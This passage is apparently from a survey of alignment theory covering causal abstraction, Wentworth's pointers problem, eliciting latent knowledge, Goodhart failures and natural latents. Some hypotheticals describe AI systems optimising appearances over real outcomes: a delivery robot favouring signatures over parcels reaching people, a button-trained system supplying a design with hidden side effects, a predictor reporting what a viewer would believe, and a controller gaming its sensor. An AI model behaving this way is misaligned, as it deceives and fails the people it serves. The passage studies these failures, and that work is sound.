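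Schooltink and Zennaro simulated 2,000 observations from the first model and 4,000 from the second, and used them to estimate the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

| Data | Divergence |
|---|---|
| First model only | 0.34 |
| Second model only | 0.77 |
| Both, merged | 0.22 |

The merged data gave the best estimate, though this is a single simulated case. Merging is riskier for humans and predators, which never appear in the same dataset. A program can fill in the missing values, but the estimate then depends on how it fills them in. Schooltink and Zennaro also show that even when every detailed model fits the coarse one perfectly, several coarse models may remain possible.

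### Finding the coarse variables

In most of this work, an expert proposes the coarse variables and then checks them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn them from detailed measurements. They assume that the detailed variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors, as when many genes act through a few shared functions. They prove that, under this assumption, a model of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the detailed model.

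To recover the factors, they also assume that each one has anchors, meaning at least one detailed variable that influences only that factor and at least one that depends only on it. The pattern of links between detailed variables then determines which variables belong to which factors, but not the factors' values, because relabelling those values changes nothing observable. If each factor is a linear function of its causes, relabelling can change only its zero point and unit.

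The learned model will be imperfect, so Saulus and colleagues also bound its error, which they measure as the distance between the results of the two routes, averaged over interventions and background conditions. If small changes in the inputs of the learned equations can't cause disproportionately large changes in their outputs, this error is at most a linear function of the quantity that training minimises. Reducing that quantity therefore lowers the bound. But the bound covers only the average error, so errors under rare interventions can still be large.

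Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. The average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one side of the mechanism was linear, and 0.63 when both sides were non-linear. In a subset of the tests, factors that they had deliberately mixed together still scored about 0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. The method also has to be given the number of factors in advance.

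Saulus and colleagues then applied it to five small neural networks trained to recognise numbers divisible by 6. On average, one learned factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, with a score of 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, though irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. They didn't test whether changing a factor would change the network's answers in the predicted way, so the experiment suggests what the factors represent but doesn't show that they can be used to control the network.

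### When the map does the computing

All these tests take τ as given, and a sufficiently complicated τ can make almost anything pass. Suppose a machine stores two bits and then looks up the answer, "same" or "different", in a table with four rows. In a coarse model of it, the machine first compares the bits, records the result in a variable c, and then reports c. Let τ set c to 1 whenever the stored bits differ, and to 0 otherwise. Setting c to 1 then means storing 01 or 10, and the machine answers "different" in both cases. Setting c to 0 means storing 00 or 11, and it answers "same". The abstraction passes even though τ computes the comparison and the machine only stores the bits before looking up its answer.

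Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this for neural networks. If each layer keeps enough information to recover the input, and a few other conditions hold, unrestricted maps can match a network to any algorithm that produces the same outputs. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task that these models couldn't perform.

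One reply is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the map in the two-bit example, because no threshold on a weighted sum of the bits separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. But it would also rule out a correct account of a system that stores information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how a system encodes information, and the test itself can't justify that assumption.

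Méloux and colleagues propose three restrictions that don't require linearity: assigning each detailed variable to at most one coarse variable, disturbing the variables left out, and intervening on several variables at once. They say these restrictions reduce the problem but don't remove it. None of the three helps in the two-bit example, because both bits belong to the same coarse variable and no bit is left out.

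A bounded agent has its own reason to prefer simple maps, because it has to compute them. If τ already performs all of the coarse model's computation, the agent saves nothing by using that model. This suggests limiting how much computation τ may use, whatever form τ takes. Such a limit would do little to exclude the two-bit map, which needs only one comparison, but it would affect the elaborate maps that Sutter and colleagues trained.

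### Choosing among valid models

Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and the stricter definitions don't provide one either. In the cholesterol example, a model that keeps LDL and HDL is valid, and so is a model that keeps only their difference. A model with a single state is trivially valid because it contains nothing to change. The difference is enough for an agent that cares only about the risk index. If the agent must also keep LDL below 160, it needs both numbers.

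Causal abstraction can therefore show whether a model gets the effects of an agent's actions right, but it doesn't determine which valid model is worth storing. A penalty on information can rank models by size and usefulness, so an agent could first reject models that get the effects of its actions wrong, then choose the smallest remaining one that serves its goals.

The first step may itself require too much computation. If the agent can switch each of twenty binary variables on, switch it off or leave it alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to check. A bounded agent can test only a sample of them, so it may accept a model that fails under a rare intervention.

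## Goals over unobserved variables and events, 2018 to 2025

Causal abstraction relates two models through a map that someone chooses and can test. A bounded agent's own models are usually less orderly. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that models the same world at several levels of accuracy and reasons mostly with the rougher models because the accurate ones take too much computation. The agent has to decide when to switch between levels, and the levels don't match perfectly.

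Suppose the delivery robot's room map has a doorway between the corridor and the office, but its laser scan shows an unbroken row of occupied cells there. If somebody has shut the door, both models are fine and the room map is only less detailed. The room map is wrong if builders have walled up the doorway, and the scan is wrong if the laser is faulty. Standard probability theory is little help here because it starts from a single set of possibilities.

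*Embedded Agency* also suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. This would explain why revolutions in physics don't change people's values. Someone who wanted her friends to be happy before quantum mechanics could still want it afterwards, because her goal wasn't defined in terms of atoms. The claim is too strong if taken literally, since a physicist may care whether a certain particle exists, but it fits most ordinary goals.

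The protection works only against changes below the level at which the agent states its goal. A footnote in *Embedded Agency* leaves open what happens to values when the high level itself changes radically. This happens in De Blanc's corridor, where the locations are the agent's highest level and the agent learns that there are five of them instead of four.

### Wanting the real thing

Two agents can also start with different high-level models, which matters when one acts for the other. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes this case in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

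His example is an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her model covers far more than she could ever calculate, because she stores rules for generating its variables and works out only the ones she needs. Programmers store an infinite list in finite memory the same way. Her utility function can be just as large, so a bounded agent like her can care about people she will never think about. If the function is a sum with one term for each person in the world, and a decision affects only the third person, she needs to compare only the third term under each option.

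The problem comes from three facts about her values:

1. **Her utility depends on latent variables.** She cares about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and she infers all of these from what she sees and hears. Her observations don't settle them, even with unlimited time to think, because a smile may be a grimace.
2. **She wants the variables themselves to have the right values.** If someone tricks her into thinking that her friends are happy, she hasn't got what she wanted.
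3. **The variables may match nothing in a better model.** She may value the happiness of ghosts.

The second fact means that her values must be about something outside her model. The third means that the variable is defined only in her model, and there may be nothing outside it for her values to be about. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to her latent variables, and to define "correspond".

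Some concepts clearly have counterparts in other world models. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells an observer about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice them. But a better model might contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost or a perpetual motion machine.

People seem to care about some things they will never observe. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would mind if they left your name off, although you would never find out. This is evidence against the view that people want their friends to be happy, and not just to seem happy, only because pretence is usually discovered.

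### What behaviour leaves open

A helper can't discover the right variables just by watching what the person does. Suppose her utility u depends on a latent variable z, and she sees an observation o after taking an action a. Define a second utility function that depends only on what she does and sees:

u′(o, a) = Σ P(z|o, a) u(z), summed over the values of z.

Here P is her own probability. Every action has the same expected utility under u and u′, so she would make the same choices with either. Her behaviour is equally consistent with caring about the world and with caring about appearances.

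The difference matters once a helper with a better model takes over. Suppose a manager assigns a value of 10 to the recipient having his parcel and 0 to his not having it, but she sees only whether a signature comes back. She thinks the recipient has the parcel with probability 0.95 if there is a signature and 0.3 if there isn't, however the robot delivers it. Then u′ is 9.5 with a signature and 3 without.

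The robot knows that the porter at reception always signs for parcels but loses half of them. It also knows that if it takes a parcel to the recipient's desk, the recipient gets it nine times in ten but signs for it only six times in ten.

| Delivery | Expected u | Expected u′ |
|---|---|---|
| To the porter | 5 | 9.5 |
| To the desk | 9 | 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.9 |

A robot that has learned u′ from her choices will give everything to the porter. It has made no mistake about her behaviour, and its beliefs about the building are better than hers.

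Asking a person to compare outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows her pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she gives low rankings to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, the system may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

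She could rank the system's actions instead, but then she has to predict their effects, which takes computing power and an accurate model. Some actions may not fit into her model at all. For example, a person from before modern science couldn't sensibly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

Choices also contain too little information. If a person can give a dollar to one of ten people and gives it to the third, her choice identifies one option out of ten, or about 3.3 bits. A full ranking of the ten possible recipients is one of 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. Her choices give no information about how she ranks people her actions can't affect.

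### When a latent variable comes apart

Abram Demski thinks the pointers problem combines several problems. People can't evaluate a whole world by their own values, so somebody has to specify what a more careful evaluation would be. A person's behaviour is consistent with many utility functions. A system that aims at whatever a person values may change those values to ones that are easier to satisfy. The problem that concerns abstraction is that the variables a person cares about may be missing from the system's model.

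His example of a missing variable is depression. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a model could link every pair, which takes ten links, or add a latent variable "depression" with one link to each symptom, which takes five. A bounded agent has good reason to prefer the smaller model. But many psychologists think the symptoms cause and reinforce one another, with no common underlying cause. A helper with the ten-link model understands the condition better than the person it is helping, but has no variable for the depression she wants to get rid of.

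If the helper used her model, it would treat depression badly. Aiming to make her believe that she is cured would be worse. Wentworth favours translating between the two models and returning an error when no good match exists. Demski doubts that a general method of translation should decide the matter. He proposes that the helper use whichever model she thinks best tracks what she cares about. She can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even if she can't follow his theory. His model qualifies if she expects his estimates to agree with the truth, even where they differ from her own.

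This seems right as an account of how people defer to experts. It gives "the real thing" a meaning without requiring the helper to share her variables. But it depends on her judgement of who is reliable, and a helper that searches for models she would trust may find one that is merely persuasive.

A similar argument applies to beliefs. If the helper combines her utility function with beliefs she doesn't trust, she has no reason to want its help. Demski therefore thinks the helper should learn her prior (her probabilities before any evidence) as well as her utility function. A review published with *The Pointers Problem* points out that if she already acts almost optimally given her prior, a helper with the same prior seems unable to do better. The review answers that the helper has different sensors and actions, including the use of a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses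 than she can.

The same review objects that the person in Wentworth's account has a fixed model, whereas a real person learns. It sketches an agent with two layers of models. A permanent "ontological model" contains the states that matter to the reward, such as "delivered" and "not delivered", and leaves much of their behaviour unspecified. Each detailed hypothesis the agent considers comes with an interpretation map ι from that hypothesis's states to the permanent ones. If r is the reward on the permanent states, a detailed state s has reward r(ι(s)).

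Like de Blanc's translation, this approach pulls the old values back through a map. But de Blanc's agent has to find the map after its model changes, while this one only considers hypotheses that already have one. Its goal therefore applies whatever it learns, but it can't adopt a hypothesis that has no interpretation, however well that hypothesis predicts. Two hypotheses may also predict the same observations but have different interpretations, in which case the agent can't determine from any amount of data which reward it is earning. The review leaves open what such an agent could guarantee.

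### Are ghosts a problem?

Several readers of Wentworth's essay thought it harmless for someone to care about ghosts. If a person wants any ghosts that exist to be happy, a helper in a world without ghosts has nothing to do. At worst, it wastes a few resources on things like incense. This is a good answer when the valued thing doesn't exist and the person's other values don't depend on it.

It is less convincing if the belief supports much of a person's morality. Demski imagines someone who tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors by being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. A helper might be able to predict what she would believe after learning that there are no ghosts. But she doesn't trust herself to react well to the news, so the helper can't infer from this prediction what she would want on reflection. Depression is difficult for another reason. The symptoms remain after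 the discovery, and someone has to decide which changes to them count as an improvement.

Another objection is that an intelligent machine will understand English, so people can identify the right variables by naming them. Wentworth replies that a machine can have a variable for what people mean and still not act on it. Suppose engineers train a system to get a button pressed, and someone promises to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The system may represent exactly what she wants and still supply a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button.

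One commenter answered that language models already do what people mean when asked to pass the butter. This is fair evidence that a usable match exists for butter, but little evidence that one exists for depression, because competent English speakers disagree about what that word refers to.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center posed the same translation problem starting from the better predictor, and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". A system predicts what a camera will record, and the problem is how to train it to report the information it has about the scene, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The obvious method, rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check, does not ensure this, because a system that reports what a person watching the video would believe gives the same answers to those questions. The two kinds of report differ only when the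 video would mislead the person, just as the manager's two utility functions differ only when signatures mislead her.

### Preferences without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski rejects a view he calls reductive utility, which makes the problem look worse than it is. This view holds that a world is a complete physical configuration and that utility is a computable function of worlds. Someone who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

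He prefers Jeffrey and Bolker's theory of desirability, which values a proposition by averaging over the more specific ways it could be true and doesn't require a most detailed description of the world. An agent can then value tables as directly as quarks, because it infers both from experience.

Demski illustrates the difference with a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the complete history can return 10 when it reaches the day of the press. If the agent never presses, the program keeps reading forever, so no program computes this utility function.

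An agent that evaluates propositions can manage with probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to never pressing, 0.25 to pressing on the first day, 0.125 to the second and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility is −7.8. Each of these calculations is finite. (An agent with these preferences would, of course, press the button at once.)

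A review of the essay points out that the method doesn't always work. Suppose a computer runs a randomly chosen program and presses the button when the program halts. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that a random program ever halts, so the expected utility is uncomputable too. A bounded agent also needs the answer soon, so computability alone isn't enough. Demski acknowledges that complicated beliefs can make the calculation extremely difficult. His preferred version drops the demand for full coherence and requires only that no easily computed series of bets can exploit the agent's expectations. An agent that meets this requirement may still procrastinate forever while believing that it will stop.

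Preferences over propositions are an improvement for a single agent whose model grows. The robot with a new laser scan can keep the proposition "the parcel is in the office" instead of having to replace it. It adds new propositions about cells and links the old and new propositions with conditional probabilities.

In de Blanc's corridor, the agent keeps the proposition "I am at the third location" and assigns it a probability given that it stands at location 3 of five. If being at the third location is worth 1 and nothing else matters, that probability is also the desirability of standing at location 3. The formula is the same as de Blanc's, but the numbers now represent uncertainty about what the order meant, not strength of preference. Suppose the agent thinks the order is equally likely to mean location 3 or location 4. Standing at either is worth 0.5, while asking first is worth 1 minus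 any loss from asking, so the agent should ask if that loss is below 0.5.

But the theory doesn't supply the conditional probabilities. The agent may know everything about a corridor with five locations and still not know whether location 3 is "the third location", so no sensor reading can settle the question. The averaging formula doesn't determine the values of the new outcomes either. If "delivered" is worth 10 and the agent then distinguishes a parcel in the recipient's hand from one on his desk, each equally likely, the two could be worth 10 each or 18 and 2, since both pairs average 10.

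With two agents, the helper may have no proposition for "depression", and the theory has no rule for adding one. Demski's proposal is therefore mostly a better statement of the pointers problem. The review similarly finds only "some hint of a solution" until somebody specifies the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with evidence.

### States made from a goal

All of these proposals start with a model and then look for the goal in it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) instead starts with an agent's goal and derives the agent's states from it. The paper follows the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept when those things serve the same purpose.

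In the theory of telic states, an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if the goal ranks them equally. The equivalence classes are the agent's states, called "telic" from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to get there, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they belong to two states, one for routes that pass the café and one for routes that don't. You can group the routes this way without first being given a map of the town.

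The agent's policy and environment together produce a distribution over experiences. Amir and colleagues measure the agent's distance from a telic state as the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between any distribution in that state and the agent's own. If you pass the café on half your walks and the goal is to pass it on three quarters of them, the distance is 0.19 bits, provided nothing else about the walks matters.

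They also let the agent's limits affect its goal. If each change of habit can cover at most 0.2 bits, you can't go directly from passing the café half the time to always passing it, a distance of 1 bit. You could get there in three steps, through 75% and 94%. When a state is out of reach from the current one, their algorithm adds an intermediate state and changes the goal to rank it between the two. This is sensible for a bounded agent. A chess player in the opening does better to aim at controlling the centre than at checkmate, which is too far off to help choose a move.

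When the agent can't detect small differences, Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most ε. The definition is then technically flawed because this relation, like near equality between the states of an MDP, isn't transitive, so it doesn't divide the distributions into separate states.

Like other goals about observations, a goal of this kind still applies when the model changes but can't express Wentworth's second fact. If the manager's experience is the same whether the recipient has his parcel or the porter has lost it, both cases belong to the same telic state. The theory also leaves much of the work to whoever specifies the goal. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 1,048,576 experiences of ten steps, and the goal has to rank distributions over them. In practice the agent would need a short description of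 the experiences it wants, such as "passes the café", and such a description already contains an abstraction.

### A goal that breaks its own abstraction

Making a coarse variable a target can make it unreliable, even when everyone agrees what it refers to. Suppose a room has four zones, each at 18 degrees, and a temperature sensor in one of them. A central boiler has always heated all four zones equally. A controller that learns from this history will find that the sensor reading always equals the room's average temperature, and can safely store one number instead of four.

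An engineer now fits a separate heater in each zone and sets a target of 21 degrees. The table counts one unit of heat per degree in each zone, on the assumption that little heat moves between zones in the time available.

| Plan | Sensor | Average | Heat used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat every zone by 3 degrees | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Heat only the sensor's zone by 3 degrees | 21 | 18.75 | 3 |
| Heat only the sensor's zone by 12 degrees | 30 | 21 | 12 |

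The first two plans both meet the target in the controller's model, but the second uses a quarter of the heat. So a controller that saves energy will choose the second and leave three zones at 18 degrees. Replacing the sensor reading with the true average rules out the second plan but allows the third, in which one zone is at 30 degrees. The third plan uses as much heat as the first but needs only one heater.

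*Embedded Agency* classifies such failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The second plan is an example of causal Goodhart, because the reading was correlated with the average but raising the reading doesn't raise the average. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the regularity held, often without warning.

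The four-zone example shows why testing an abstraction on ordinary actions isn't enough. Suppose that 1% of the heating plans in use warm only the sensor's zone. The coarse model is then right 99% of the time, and its average error is 0.0225 degrees. Random tests can easily miss such a rare error. But the controller looks for the cheapest plan that reaches the target, and that is always a plan for which the model is wrong by 2.25 degrees.

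*Embedded Agency* discusses quantilization as one remedy. The agent picks at random from the best-looking fraction q of a trusted set of actions. If the model overstates results by c on average across the set, it overstates the chosen action's result by at most c/q on average. A controller that picks from the best 10% of plans has an expected error of at most 0.0225/0.1 = 0.225 degrees. At 1%, the limit is 2.25 degrees, which no longer offers protection. The method also needs a trusted set, and past plans for the boiler wouldn't include any that use the new heaters.

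A controller that still has the detailed model can also plan with the coarse one and then use the detailed one to check only the chosen plan, which takes far less computation than checking every plan. This check requires information about why the target was set. The controller should reject the second and third plans if the aim was comfort for people in every zone. But if one person is working beside the sensor and the other zones are empty, the second plan is the best of the three.

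## Natural latents: variables that other agents must also have, 2020 to 2026

The pointers problem would be much easier if some variables were certain to have counterparts in every good model of the same world. Wentworth thought that trees probably had such counterparts and that ghosts might not, and from 2020 he looked for the property that distinguishes the two kinds of variable. He first proposed that an abstraction of a system keeps only the information that is relevant far away from the system.

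Suppose people pass a two-bit message down a long line. Everyone copies the first bit correctly, but each person has a 10% chance of flipping the second. After one step, the second bit carries 0.53 bits of information about the original, and after ten steps it carries 0.008. The first bit still carries 1 bit, so someone far down the line can ignore the second. Wentworth proved that, in chains like this, only information that the links pass on without loss survives in the limit. In a gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules but conserve the total energy, so a later observer can still learn about the energy.

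This approach is weak because it relies on the limit of infinitely many steps, while a bounded agent mostly deals with things ten steps away. If each person flips the second bit only once in a thousand times, that bit still carries 0.92 bits of information after ten steps, although the information would eventually disappear too. The later theory therefore drops distance and compares separate parts of the world directly.

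### Mediation and redundancy

In a 2023 forum post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and David Lorell set out two conditions on a latent variable and a set of observables X₁, …, Xₙ, such as readings from different places or times. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gave a simpler version of both conditions.

A latent variable mediates between the observables if they are independent of one another given its value. The paper's example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones because they give evidence about the bias, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the others.

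A latent variable is redundant if each observable Xᵢ alone determines it, so that it equals fᵢ(Xᵢ) for some function fᵢ. Anyone can tell a bicycle's colour from any one of several small patches of a photograph, so the colour is redundant over those patches.

A natural latent meets both conditions. For example, temperature is a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium when the observables are distant chunks of the gas. Each chunk contains enough molecules to reveal the temperature by itself, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in another.

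In real cases, the mediation and redundancy conditions hold only approximately. For two observables X₁ and X₂, the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once the latent variable Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains when only one observable is known.

The latent variable "working hours", which explained why the lights in two rooms tend to be on together, mediates exactly but isn't redundant, because seeing one light still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is working hours. If the robot can see five windows in each wing of the building, seeing either wing alone leaves only 0.04 bits. "Working hours" is therefore close to a natural latent over wings, though not over single windows.

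The observables can also be states of the same system at two different times. Suppose a robot moves every minute to a random spot in its current room, with a 0.1% chance of moving to the other room instead. Its current room mediates exactly between its position now and its position ten minutes later, and the later position leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which room it is in now. Its position a thousand minutes later leaves 0.99 bits, so the room is no longer redundant. Simon and Ando's aggregate variables work on a limited range of time scales for the same reason.

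### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem connects two different latent variables. If Λ mediates between the observables, and R is redundant over them, then Λ determines R.

The proof for two observables and exact conditions starts from the fact that R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. If f₁(X₁) then has some value with probability p, the probability that both have that value is p, because they are equal, and also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1, and R can have only one value once Λ is fixed.

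Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams that show how a probability distribution factorises. A later proof needs only standard inequalities from information theory. For two observables it has three steps:

1. Someone who knows Λ has some remaining uncertainty about R. X₁ would remove part of it and leave the rest, so H(R|Λ) = I(R;X₁|Λ) + H(R|X₁,Λ). The last term is at most H(R|X₁).
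2. R can't give more information about X₁ than R and X₂ give together, so I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(R;X₁|X₂,Λ).
3. The last term in step 2 can't exceed the uncertainty about R that remains after X₂ is known, which is at most H(R|X₂).

Putting these together gives

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The uncertainty about R given Λ is thus at most the mediation error of Λ plus R's two redundancy errors. The paper's bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating a thousand die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

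Because a natural latent is redundant, every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. For example, the complete state of the gas between two chunks also mediates between them, so it must determine their temperature. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, such as whether the gas is above 50°C. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they can differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

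### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines it too, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, and for them the second batch gives little information about which side came up more often in the first.

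The theorem implies that the bias must nearly determine the median. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, which bounds the remaining uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Carol could record the proportion of heads in the first batch more finely, and the table gives approximate errors for three ways of doing so.

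| What Carol records about the first batch | Uncertainty left by the second batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| Which half the proportion of heads is in | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Which hundredth | 2.8 bits | Under 0.1 bits |

None of these records makes both errors small. Longer batches allow finer records, but there is always a last digit that each batch only partly determines. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent, but it meets the strict definition only if we tolerate an error of about one bit. This error hardly matters for a gas, because a chunk of 10²⁰ molecules determines the temperature to about ten significant figures, and one uncertain bit is a small part of the information the chunks share.

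An exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given some variable that each of them determines with certainty. Suppose two robots are always in the same room as each other on the eight-cell floor, and move independently within that room. The room is then an exact natural latent over their positions. If the robots also avoid standing in the same cell, their positions share another 0.42 bits of information beyond the room, and no exact natural latent exists.

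*Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two single flips of a coin of unknown bias, which have no good natural latent because they reveal too little about the bias. It also explains that a latent variable can be too precise. Someone who knows the exact average of a thousand die rolls and all but one of the rolls can work out the last one. Conditioning on the exact average therefore makes the rolls dependent on one another, whereas mediation requires them to be independent given the latent.

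### Translation between two agents

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions from very different models. Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. The 2025 paper examines when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. It assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂.

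If Alice's latent variable is natural, she has this guarantee. Hers is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines hers.

Suppose Alice's variable is "working hours" and the observables are the lights in two wings. Bob instead records the hour of the week, which has 168 values, and predicts the lights from that. To translate an hour into Alice's variable, he predicts the lights in either wing and applies her rule for telling from the lights whether it is working hours. The theorem guarantees that nearly all the patterns he considers likely for that hour will give the same answer. Alice can't translate in the other direction, because "working hours" doesn't determine the hour.

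Conversely, if Alice's latent variable mediates and she has the guarantee against every possible Bob, her variable must be natural. Bob may use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ always mediates between itself and X₂. Once its value is known, X₁ has no remaining uncertainty that could be related to X₂. The guarantee then requires that X₁ determine Alice's variable. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine her variable too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

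The converse holds only if Alice's variable mediates. A constant is a function of any variable Bob might use, so it can always be translated perfectly, but it carries no information.

The converse is less compelling if Bob is bounded. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable, he stores the entire appearance of one wing and has no theory of why its lights are on. The definition allows this, but he may not have enough memory. If Alice knew that Bob could store only a few bits, she might be able to safely use a variable that isn't natural.

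### When the agents' models differ too much

The bounds allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require both agents to give the observables exactly the same probabilities. Suppose two cameras each record a million random-looking bits. Alice is certain that they film the same scene, so for her the recording is an exact natural latent. Bob agrees, except that he gives a probability of 0.001 to the second camera being in another building. The divergence between Alice's predictions and Bob's is only 0.0014 bits. Yet by Bob's probabilities, the second recording leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the first, so the redundancy condition fails badly when measured in bits. This may matter little in practice, since Bob still expects the recordings to match 99.9% of the time.

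An agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted badly, so the theorem's assumption that the old and new models agree is demanding. De Blanc's agent, for example, discovered the fifth location because the corridor took one more step to cross than its old model predicted, so the theorem doesn't apply to that discovery. The theorem fits a change in physics better, since a new theory usually agrees with the old one about the cases the old one got right. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could make their concepts last by using natural latents over such cases.

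The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose each of two rooms has a temperature sensor and a light sensor, and the whole building has one heating switch and one lighting switch, set independently. If the agents group the four readings by room, the natural latent is the pair of switch settings, which carries 2 bits. If they group the readings by sensor type, the two groups are independent and the natural latent is a constant. The predictions are identical in both cases. The paper assumes that Alice and Bob can settle on a division but doesn't explain how they would find a useful one.

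Bob's latent variable also has to account for everything the observables share, but a bounded agent often leaves some of this out on purpose, as the heating controller did with humidity. If Bob's variable leaves 1 bit of shared information unexplained, the bound on his uncertainty about Alice's variable is at least 1 bit. That bound guarantees nothing when Alice's variable has only two values, because uncertainty about a two-valued variable can't exceed 1 bit anyway.

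### Latent variables with noise in them

The 2023 conditions were weaker than those in the 2025 paper. They required only that, once one observable is known, the other give little or no further information about the latent variable, so I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) must both be small. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "stochastic natural latent" for a variable that meets these conditions and also mediates between the observables. A deterministic natural latent is the stricter version, in which each observable must determine the variable.

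A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an everyday example. Depending on the temperature, your bathroom mirror may be foggy and you may have goose pimples. Suppose the two are independent given the temperature, and each provides all the information about the temperature that the other could. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although neither sign reveals its exact value. The deterministic natural latent is probably which side of some threshold the temperature is on. As another reader pointed out, this works only if the mirror and your skin react at about the same temperature.

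The stochastic conditions are easier to meet but guarantee less. A variable that combines the coin's bias with next month's rainfall in Honolulu would meet them as well as the bias alone does, because the flips give no information about the rainfall. Bob could never recover the rainfall from his own model. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) therefore looked at variables with almost no uncertainty left once the observables are known, which are approximately unique.

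Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, one meeting the stricter, deterministic definition also exists, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, because one can remove the noise and keep the part that both observables determine. In August 2025 they announced a proof for approximate conditions, with a multiple of about 9.

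Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). One step replaced the latent variable with another whose errors were supposed to be only slightly larger, but with Lorell's help they found cases in which the increase had no limit. They still believed the conjecture. In extensive numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic variable was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They failed to find a proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two.

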